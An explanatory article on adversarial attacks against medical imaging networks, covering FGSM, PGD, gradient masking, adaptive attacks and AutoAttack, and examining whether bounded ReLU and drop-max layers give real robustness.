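# Bounded activations and drop-max layers as defences against adversarial inputs in diagnostic networks

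## What are adversarial inputs, and why do they matter for diagnostic networks?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. With images, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A doctor who compares an altered breast scan with the original may see no difference, even though the network's answer changes from "malignant" to "benign". Researchers first described the effect in 2013 on ordinary photographs, and others have since reproduced it on X-rays, MRI scans, ultrasound, retinal photographs and tissue slides.

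Most defences change the images a network learns from, or clean up each image before the network receives it. An architectural defence changes the network's layers instead. The bounded ReLU caps the values that pass from one layer to the next. The drop-max layer discards the largest value in each small patch of the image and passes on the second largest. Both take only a few lines of code. Judging whether they work is harder, because it depends on what a diagnostic network computes and how an attacker tries to change the result.

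### From scan to diagnosis

A greyscale ultrasound image of a breast lump, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, is a grid of 50,176 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a stack of layers, and each layer does a simple calculation on the previous layer's output.

The basic calculation is convolution, in which a filter, a small grid of weights (say 3 × 3) set by training, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large sum where dark tissue borders bright tissue on its right, as along one edge of the lump. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the feature map. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces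 its own map.

Each number in the map then goes through an activation function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear formula. The ReLU has no upper limit, so a value of 500 stays 500.

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a 2 × 2 window holds 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the output is 0.9. The idea is that a strong response to an edge matters more than the edge's exact position.

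After many such rounds, the deeper maps respond to larger patterns, such as a ragged margin or the shadow behind a lump. A final layer combines these maps into one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2.0 for malignant and 1.2 for benign become 69% and 31%. To reverse this diagnosis, an attacker has to close the 0.8 gap between the logits.

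### The budget, and what the attacker knows

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. For an image *x* with correct label *y* and a network *f*, an adversarial input is

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \quad \text{with } f(\hat{x}) \neq y \text{ and } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here δ is the added pattern, *d* measures distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The distance is most often the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε.

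A budget of 5/255 is typical. An ordinary digital image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a pixel at level 120 may end up anywhere from 115 to 125. On the 0-to-1 scale, that is a shift of up to 0.0196. *MIRST-DM* (Sun, Xian and colleagues, 2022), the breast ultrasound study that introduced the drop-max layer, used this budget.

A change of two per cent of the brightness range can matter, possibly because networks behave almost linearly and small changes add up in a linear sum. Dong and colleagues trace this explanation to Ian Goodfellow's early work. For example, a filter might cover 7 × 7 pixels, with weights of size 0.1. An attacker who brightens every pixel under a positive weight and darkens every pixel under a negative one by that amount shifts the sum by 49 × 0.1 × 0.0196, or about 0.1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by a seventh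 as much. With thousands of inputs instead of 49, the difference is much larger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, measured that difference on slides of bowel tissue. They computed one fixed pattern, with a budget of 20/255, and added it to every image. The accuracy of the network they had built it against fell to 12.27%, close to chance for nine tissue types. Random noise within the same budget did almost nothing. (These networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and not convolutional networks.)

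How well an attacker can choose δ depends on their access to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's design and all its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks this information, but can query the network many times and keep whatever changes do damage, or build the adversarial input on a substitute network and rely on it to transfer to the target. For example, the pattern that Wang and colleagues built against one pathology network cut the accuracy of a second network that they had not used to make it from 97.23% to 25.52%.

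### Three standard attacks

Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's output is. During training, the gradient shows which way to adjust each weight to make the output less wrong. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find which way to change each pixel to make the output more wrong.

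The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

*L* is the loss, and sign(·) keeps only the direction. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is fast but crude, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and a single large step can go beyond the region where that description is accurate.

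Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget. Sun and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach the edge of a budget of 0.0196. Many versions start from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image, as *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes.

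Sun and colleagues used the L∞ form of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which works much like PGD but with a different loss function. FGSM and PGD normally use cross-entropy, which depends on the softmax probabilities. When a network is very confident, those probabilities hardly change and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The CW loss compares the logits directly, so it still provides a usable gradient. This makes it useful against defences that happen to make the probabilities less responsive to changes in the input.

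### Measured damage

Very small perturbations can fool networks that read medical images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked three network designs adapted to find pneumonia on children's chest X-rays, tumours on brain MRI and disease on retinal photographs. The perturbations ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, which is at most two and a half grey levels. On images that the networks had classified correctly, PGD flipped between 93% and 100% of the predictions, and FGSM flipped 71%.

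Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be stated because the result depends on it. FGSM left 29% of the correct predictions unchanged, but PGD left at most 7%, and a better attack might leave fewer still. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a high figure means little unless the reader knows how strong the attack was.

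*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same point less clearly. It reports AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. In detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), PGD reduced a DenseNet's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.453, but that of a ResNet, another common design, only from 0.756 to 0.745. When the same ResNet design had to recognise many diseases at once, PGD reduced its AUROC from 0.781 to 0.503. On breast ultrasound, Sun and colleagues measured the F1 score of an undefended ResNet-50, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer calls that were right. It dropped from 0.798 to 0.014 under FGSM and to zero under PGD and CW. When an undefended network holds up against PGD, the more likely explanation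 is probably that the attack was poorly suited to the task, not that the network is robust.

### Why changing a layer might help

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it is still learning and train it on the results. Dong and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

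The inner part searches for the pattern δ within the budget that increases the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. Training takes longer because every step includes an attack, and the network often loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

Architectural defences might protect a network with fewer resources than other methods. They aim to limit how much a small change in the input grows as it passes through the layers. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so with a constant of 2 the outputs differ by at most twice as much as the inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 2 could together magnify a change up to 1,024 times. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram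 classification* reports that earlier research linked large local Lipschitz constants to adversarial instability. If the growth happens mainly in a few very large values, a layer that caps or discards them might stop it early.

Sun and colleagues make a similar argument about max-pooling. They use "unstable features" to mean the maximum values in the pooling windows, which they consider sensitive to small changes in the image. In the window with 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, an attacker who raises the 0.9 to 1.1 changes the output by the full 0.2, and the other three values do not dampen the change. Sun and colleagues argue that perturbations reach the final decision through these maxima, so they propose dropping the maxima near the start of the network.

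Dong and colleagues describe work by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors, who use a similar term, "non-robust features", for something else. They mean patterns in the training images that do help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. These patterns belong to the data and not to any particular layer. If Ilyas and co-authors are right, it is far from obvious that removing the maxima would remove the problem, because a fragile pattern can also appear in the second-largest values.

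A second reason for doubt is that the 7 × 7 example needed no extreme values, only many small shifts in the same direction, and a cap has no effect on values that stay below it. A cap can, however, interfere with the attack. Above the cap the output no longer changes, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM or PGD may stall even though adversarial inputs still exist nearby, which is called gradient masking.

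### What is different about diagnosis

Medical datasets are small compared with collections of photographs. Sun and colleagues had 1,190 ultrasound images, 726 of benign and 464 of malignant tumours, while ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, has more than 14 million images. They argue that with so few examples it is hard to learn a smooth boundary between the classes through adversarial training, and that defences which worked well on photographs do not work as well on medical images. A defence built into a layer is appealing largely because it needs no extra data.

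Dong and colleagues point out that the part of a medical image that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels, so a defence that cleans up the image could erase that part. In principle, a layer that discards the strongest response in each window carries a similar risk, because it could discard the response to a tiny bright calcification that may matter to the diagnosis.

Medical images may also be easier to attack than photographs. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks aimed at lesions, cites Ma and colleagues' finding that smaller perturbations suffice, although the resulting images are easier to detect as fakes. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites earlier work in which changing each pixel by at most 0.004, a single grey level, reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

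Ultrasound images are full of speckle, a natural grain that can hide an added pattern. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested a black-box attack that strengthened the speckle around the edge of a thyroid nodule, using at most 500 queries per clip. The attack reduced the overlap between the network's outline of the nodule and the radiologist's (the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match) from 0.76 to 0.47. The network was outlining nodules, not diagnosing them, and some pixels changed by about 0.27, far more than a budget of 5/255 would allow. Even so, the altered images scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals.

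Some diagnostic errors also do more harm than others. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer can go untreated for months. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these errors, so studies of cancer networks also report sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that the network finds.

### Who would do this, and could they?

Money is the motive cited most often. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) mentions a fraudulent insurance claim that a model wrongly scores as low-risk, and a scan altered to avoid an automated screening flag. Both examples appear in its discussion of work by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that medicine is an attractive target. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, lists more of their reasons. Clinics take images in a standard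 way, so an attack need not survive changes in lighting or position. Many medical networks share the same few designs, so one attack may work on several. Tampering is also hard to prove in cases where experts disagree.

Pal and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter an image before it reaches the network, break into the software that processes it, or change it in transit between systems. An attacker may not need access to the network itself. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) notes that transferable attacks and openly published designs make attacks easier. Wang and colleagues needed 900 images and about 13 minutes on a single workstation to produce their pattern.

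Some researchers are less worried about these attacks. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write that they are generally "not a major concern for clinical MRI systems", because those systems are typically closed and require a password. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, add that an expert may easily catch an attack made of faint noise, because the tumour is still plainly visible and contradicts the network's answer. Pal and colleagues provide some support for this. They used an image-generating model to alter chest X-rays, without a fixed limit on how much the pixels could change, and a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the many-disease task.

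Expert review and passwords offer only limited protection. Zhou and colleagues also tested a kind of tampering that they consider harder for an expert to catch than faint noise, in which a generative model adds cancerous tissue to a mammogram or removes it. This hid 42 of the 44 cancers that their diagnostic network had found, and five radiologists who were asked to pick out the fakes spotted between 29% and 71% of them. A doctor also has to look at the image to catch a contradiction, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, point to a system for diabetic eye disease that US regulators authorised in 2018 to work without a specialist's interpretation. Passwords keep out strangers but do much less to stop a clinic from submitting its own altered scans for payment.

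The attacks with measured results here all took place in laboratories, and the objection from Heckel and colleagues seems fair for a well-run hospital scanner today. They also mention a non-criminal use of adversarial inputs, which researchers build to find out how badly a network can fail when an image changes only slightly.

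## How can a network resist an attack without being robust?

Robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness because an attack can fail even when an adversarial input exists within the perturbation budget. Suppose PGD fools a network on 40 of 100 breast scans, which gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If a better attack also fools it on 25 of the other 60, the figure drops to 35%, and no later attack can raise it.

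*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Some researchers build networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), these were still less robust than networks with adversarial training. For most architectural defences, the evidence consists of failed attacks, and its strength depends on why they failed.

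### How a gradient becomes useless

FGSM, PGD and CW all follow the gradient, so gradient masking can defeat all three.

The simplest cause is a gradient of zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

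where *z* stands for the logits, *p* for the softmax probabilities and *y* for the correct class. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, *p_y* is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 does not alter any diagnosis, and the same pixel changes still reverse it. But for a scan with logits of 2.0 for malignant and 1.2 for benign, the gap between the logits grows from 0.8 to 800, and the probability of "benign" becomes about *e*⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard number formats. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

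Croce and Hein tested a published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. With the original logits, almost every element of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

A gradient can also be numerically unstable, so small that rounding errors outweigh it. FGSM keeps only the sign of each element, so it turns those errors into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions. Operations with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, also leave the attacker with a missing or incorrect gradient. Athalye and colleagues call these problems "shattered gradients".

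On a jagged loss surface, the gradient may be correct at one point but give almost no information about the loss a short step away. The k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps only the largest outputs of a layer, is designed to produce such a surface. A network can also add fresh noise each time it runs. A single gradient then reflects only one draw of the noise, so an attacker has to average over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

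### The saturated networks of 2017

An early case involved activation functions. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) wanted artificial networks to work like the branches that carry signals into a brain cell. Many of these branches behave like switches, either far below or far above their threshold, so small changes in the input do not add up.

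Activation functions have flat regions where this can happen. The sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), levels off near 0 and near 1, and the ReLU is flat for all negative values. (A bounded ReLU has a second flat region, above its cap.) Nayebi and Ganguli pushed activations into these regions by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{i} \phi_c\big(h_i^l\big)$$

Here *h* is the value that enters activation *i* in layer *l*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the ReLU, φ_c is the distance from the flat region, max(0, *h*), and for the sigmoid it is the slope of the curve at *h*. Training with this penalty produces a saturated network, in which a small change in the input barely changes most activations.

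Saturation looked excellent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, it raised the accuracy of a sigmoid network from 0% to 94.43% and that of a convolutional network from 5.62% to 98.45%. Adversarial training achieved only 81.71% and 83.83% on the same designs.

In April 2017, Brendel and Bethge, in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own three-layer versions and saw the same effect. They then attacked the saturated networks again with a more stable estimate of the gradient:

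| Network | Unaltered digits | Plain FGSM | Stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged. The 96.6% accuracy under attack was therefore essentially the network's accuracy on unaltered digits.

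Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradient by making the sigmoids less steep while they calculated it. If a value of 40 enters a sigmoid, the output rounds to 1 and the computed slope is zero. If the curve is ten times less steep, the output is still 0.98, but the slope is about 0.0018, which an attacker can use. They built the adversarial inputs with these less steep sigmoids and then gave them to the original network. In the ReLU version, the softmax at the end had saturated, so they scaled down the final layer instead.

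They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's source code, and wrote that they could not be certain the same attack would work on the original networks. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown that the reported robustness was more than a numerical effect. A numerical effect seems a likely explanation, since the two sets of networks had similar patterns of weights and activations. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to stronger, many-step attacks, but those relied on gradients too and could have failed for the same reason.

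Defensive distillation, another early defence, saturates the network's last layer. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), repeated its original evaluation on 100 standard benchmark images and measured a robust accuracy of 95%. When they bypassed the softmax and attacked the logits directly, the accuracy fell to 1%.

### Masking in undefended networks

Gradient masking also occurs in networks that have no defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found it in networks trained on small photographs and on pictures of house numbers. One CIFAR-10 network kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255. When Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero losses and for the behaviour of the ReLU and max-pooling, its accuracy fell to 0.07%.

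Max-pooling can weaken a gradient-based attack because the gradient passes only through the largest value in each window. If the perturbation makes a different value the largest, the attack has used the gradient for the wrong value. In one CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 changed which value was largest for 20.6% of the max-pooling outputs. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced the ReLU and max-pooling with smooth approximations when they calculated the gradient. This usually lowered accuracy under PGD by less than one percentage point, but it lowered accuracy under FGSM by ten points for one network trained on house numbers. A drop-max layer also passes on a single value per window, so it probably has the same effect on attacks.

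A network can also appear robust because the attack uses too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. Under PGD with five steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Each one would be very unlikely if the attack were working properly.

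- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. PGD can correct its course after each step, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and has the gradient as well. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading.
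- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attacker has only gained options.
- An attack with no budget limit does not reach 100% success. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a malignant scan with a benign one outright, so any remaining failure is the fault of the attack.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses. Random noise is a very inefficient way to fool a network, and a working gradient should easily beat it.

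These checks take little effort, and some need no new experiment. In the medical image tests by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, for example, PGD did more damage than FGSM, as it should. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends plotting success rate against budget, which would make the third and fourth signs easy to see. Researchers still compare black-box attacks with white-box ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which used small images of clothing and handwritten characters, a gradient-free attack did worse than PGD on most of the classifiers tested, as it should, but the comparison exposed masking in one of them.

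The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. In the conference version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every masking defence they knew of showed at least one sign, but they warned that the list might be incomplete. Others began to treat the absence of signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs.

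A defence that uses random noise was tested on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and adversarial training throughout. Under the PGD attack, the network kept 50.94% accuracy without the noise and 60.60% with one version of it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the defence had left the network weaker than it was without the noise.

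### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack uses a description of the defence to target whatever makes ordinary attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues developed a widely used technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network normally to get its output, but when calculating the gradient, replaces the layer that lacks a usable derivative with a similar function that has one. For JPEG compression, the replacement can return the image unchanged, because compression changes it so little. The smooth versions of the ReLU and max-pooling that Lee and Chandrakasan used are also replacements of this kind.

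Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and related techniques to examine nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all tested on ordinary images. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

More papers then began to include adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reduced the accuracy of thirteen more published defences to substantially below the claimed figures. Nearly all of the original papers had already included some adaptive attack, but it was often one designed for an earlier defence and reused without being changed to suit the new one.

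For each of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and its code and guessed why the original attack might have failed. They wrote a loss function that gradient descent could optimise, tested it, and revised it if it did not work. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

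Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although many authors claim that their defence works best in such a combination. If the defence weakens the attack used during training, the network learns from poor adversarial inputs. This matters for architectural defences, which researchers often combine with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness is convincing only if the defence has been tested against a strong adaptive attack, but they do not dismiss the underlying ideas as worthless.

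### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two research teams may build very different ones. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a fixed test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after each one.

Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

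$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here *m* is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up the logits doesn't defeat an attack that uses this loss, as it can with cross-entropy. A network that only separates benign from malignant tumours has no third logit, so anyone testing it has to use a different loss. AutoAttack's standard version targets one chosen wrong class at a time and needs at least four classes.

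The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where masking stops the other three.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They call it a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists the best-known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack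 figure because other attacks sometimes do better.

AutoAttack can also badly overestimate robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising front end before an ordinary image classifier and trained it very briefly, so that its output was almost identical to its input. On CIFAR-10, one of these systems kept 88% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps. The system was fully differentiable and had none of the usual causes of masking. Yet its accuracy fell to 0% when they used BPDA to ignore the front end.

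The full AutoAttack would have caught this, because it includes Square Attack, which reduced the accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then made each query draw at random on a set of three such systems. Square Attack compares the network's scores before and after each change to the image, but now the scores could differ because of the random draw rather than the change. With classifiers that had also had some adversarial training, the ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best leaderboard entry they list for that budget scored 71.1%. Their adaptive attack, which built adversarial inputs against the classifiers alone and passed them through the full system, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

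RobustBench does not accept randomised networks, and AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects one, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The version recommended for randomised networks contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. AutoAttack worked well on a random ensemble without front ends, so randomness alone was not the problem. A hospital research team could easily make a network random by accident. Boytsov and colleagues note that this happens if someone leaves a model in training mode, where a common technique called dropout switches off parts of it at random.

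### Checking the attack itself

Since 2022, several groups have built tools that test the attack instead of the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues plant an adversarial input and see whether the attack finds it. For each image, they collect random points well inside the budget and others at its edge. They then replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the two groups in different classes. This guarantees that at least one point within the budget counts as an adversarial input. If the attack cannot find one, it is too weak to support any claim about the original network. The evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

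Pintor and colleagues monitor the attack while it runs, using six indicators of problems such as zero gradients, random outputs and a loss that is still improving when the attack stops. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. They stress that a clean result on all six indicators does not rule out a stronger attack.

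The software used to run an attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Readers of a medical paper therefore need to know which software ran the attack as well as which attack was used.

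Newer work has made strong attacks faster. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* presented an untargeted version of APGD that starts with cross-entropy loss and then switches to DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the version that tries the wrong classes one by one took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%.

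*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that screens a network for masking before running compute-heavy attacks. On CIFAR-10 models, 92% of its warnings were correct, but this figure does not show how many masked networks it missed.

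## Does a bounded ReLU make a network robust?

An ordinary ReLU passes on every positive value unchanged, however large it is. A bounded ReLU does this only up to a cap, *t*:

$$f_t(z) = \begin{cases} 0, & z < 0 \\ z, & 0 \le z < t \\ t, & z \ge t \end{cases}$$

A bounded ReLU with a cap of 1 turns the values −3, 0.4 and 500 into 0, 0.4 and 1. It was first used to keep training stable, which can be difficult when values have no upper limit, as the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) explains. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) proposed it as a defence. The paper gives medical imaging as one reason to care about security, but its experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs.

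They reason that a cap stops small changes to the pixels from growing from layer to layer. A cap that is too low also blocks useful information, and one that is too high makes the function behave like an ordinary ReLU. They used a cap of 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

### The stability argument

Zantedeschi and colleagues support this with two bounds on how far a network's output *F* can move when the input changes by Δx. With an ordinary ReLU,

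$$\|F(x) - F(x + \Delta x)\| \le M\,\|\Delta x\|,$$

where *M* is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. With a bounded ReLU,

$$\|F(x) - F(x + \Delta x)\| \le t\,\|\mathbf{1}\|.$$

The symbol **1** stands for a list of ones, one for each output. They point out that the second bound is tighter if *t* is small enough, and that it does not depend on the network's learned weights. They conclude that the cap makes the network more stable.

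The second bound is true, but it does not depend on Δx. It is the greatest possible distance between two output vectors whose entries all lie between 0 and *t*. For a capped layer with 100 outputs and a cap of 1, *t*‖**1**‖ is 10 in the Euclidean norm. If *M* is 20, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the output of an ordinary network by at most 2. The bound for the capped network allows a movement of 10 for the same perturbation, and also for one that replaces the whole scan with another patient's. The capped network's bound is tighter only for perturbations longer than 0.5.

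In a deep network *M* can be enormous, so *t*‖**1**‖ may be the smaller number even for a tiny perturbation. That smaller bound doesn't help much, because 10 is the full width of the output range, which leaves room for any change of diagnosis. The first bound also holds for a bounded ReLU, which never stretches a distance more than an ordinary ReLU does, but that guarantee doesn't depend on the cap.

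The bound also stops being independent of the weights after the last capped layer. The final layer multiplies the capped values by learned weights to produce the logits, and the diagnosis depends on the gap between the logits. If *F* instead means the whole network, including the softmax, the bound excludes nothing, because with ten classes and a cap of 1 it allows a distance of about 3.2, while two lists of probabilities can never be more than about 1.4 apart.

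### Rescaling the cap away

A lower cap might seem to solve the problem, since *t*‖**1**‖ shrinks with *t*. But a bounded ReLU with one cap is just a rescaled version of a bounded ReLU with another:

$$f_t(z) = t \cdot f_1(z/t)$$

Suppose a value of 0.4 enters a bounded ReLU with a cap of 1, and the next layer multiplies the output by 3. The result is 1.2. If an attacker raises the 0.4 to 0.5, the result becomes 1.5, a change of 0.3.

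Now suppose we lower the cap to 0.01, divide the weights leading into the function by 100, and multiply the weight after it by 100. The function receives 0.004 and outputs 0.004, which the next layer multiplies by 300 to give 1.2 again. The attacker's change raises the 0.004 to 0.005, which gives 1.5. The perturbation inside the capped layer is a hundred times smaller, but its effect on the answer is the same. Values above the cap also match. An input of 1.7 gives 1 × 3 = 3 in the first version, and the corresponding input of 0.017 gives 0.01 × 300 = 3 in the second.

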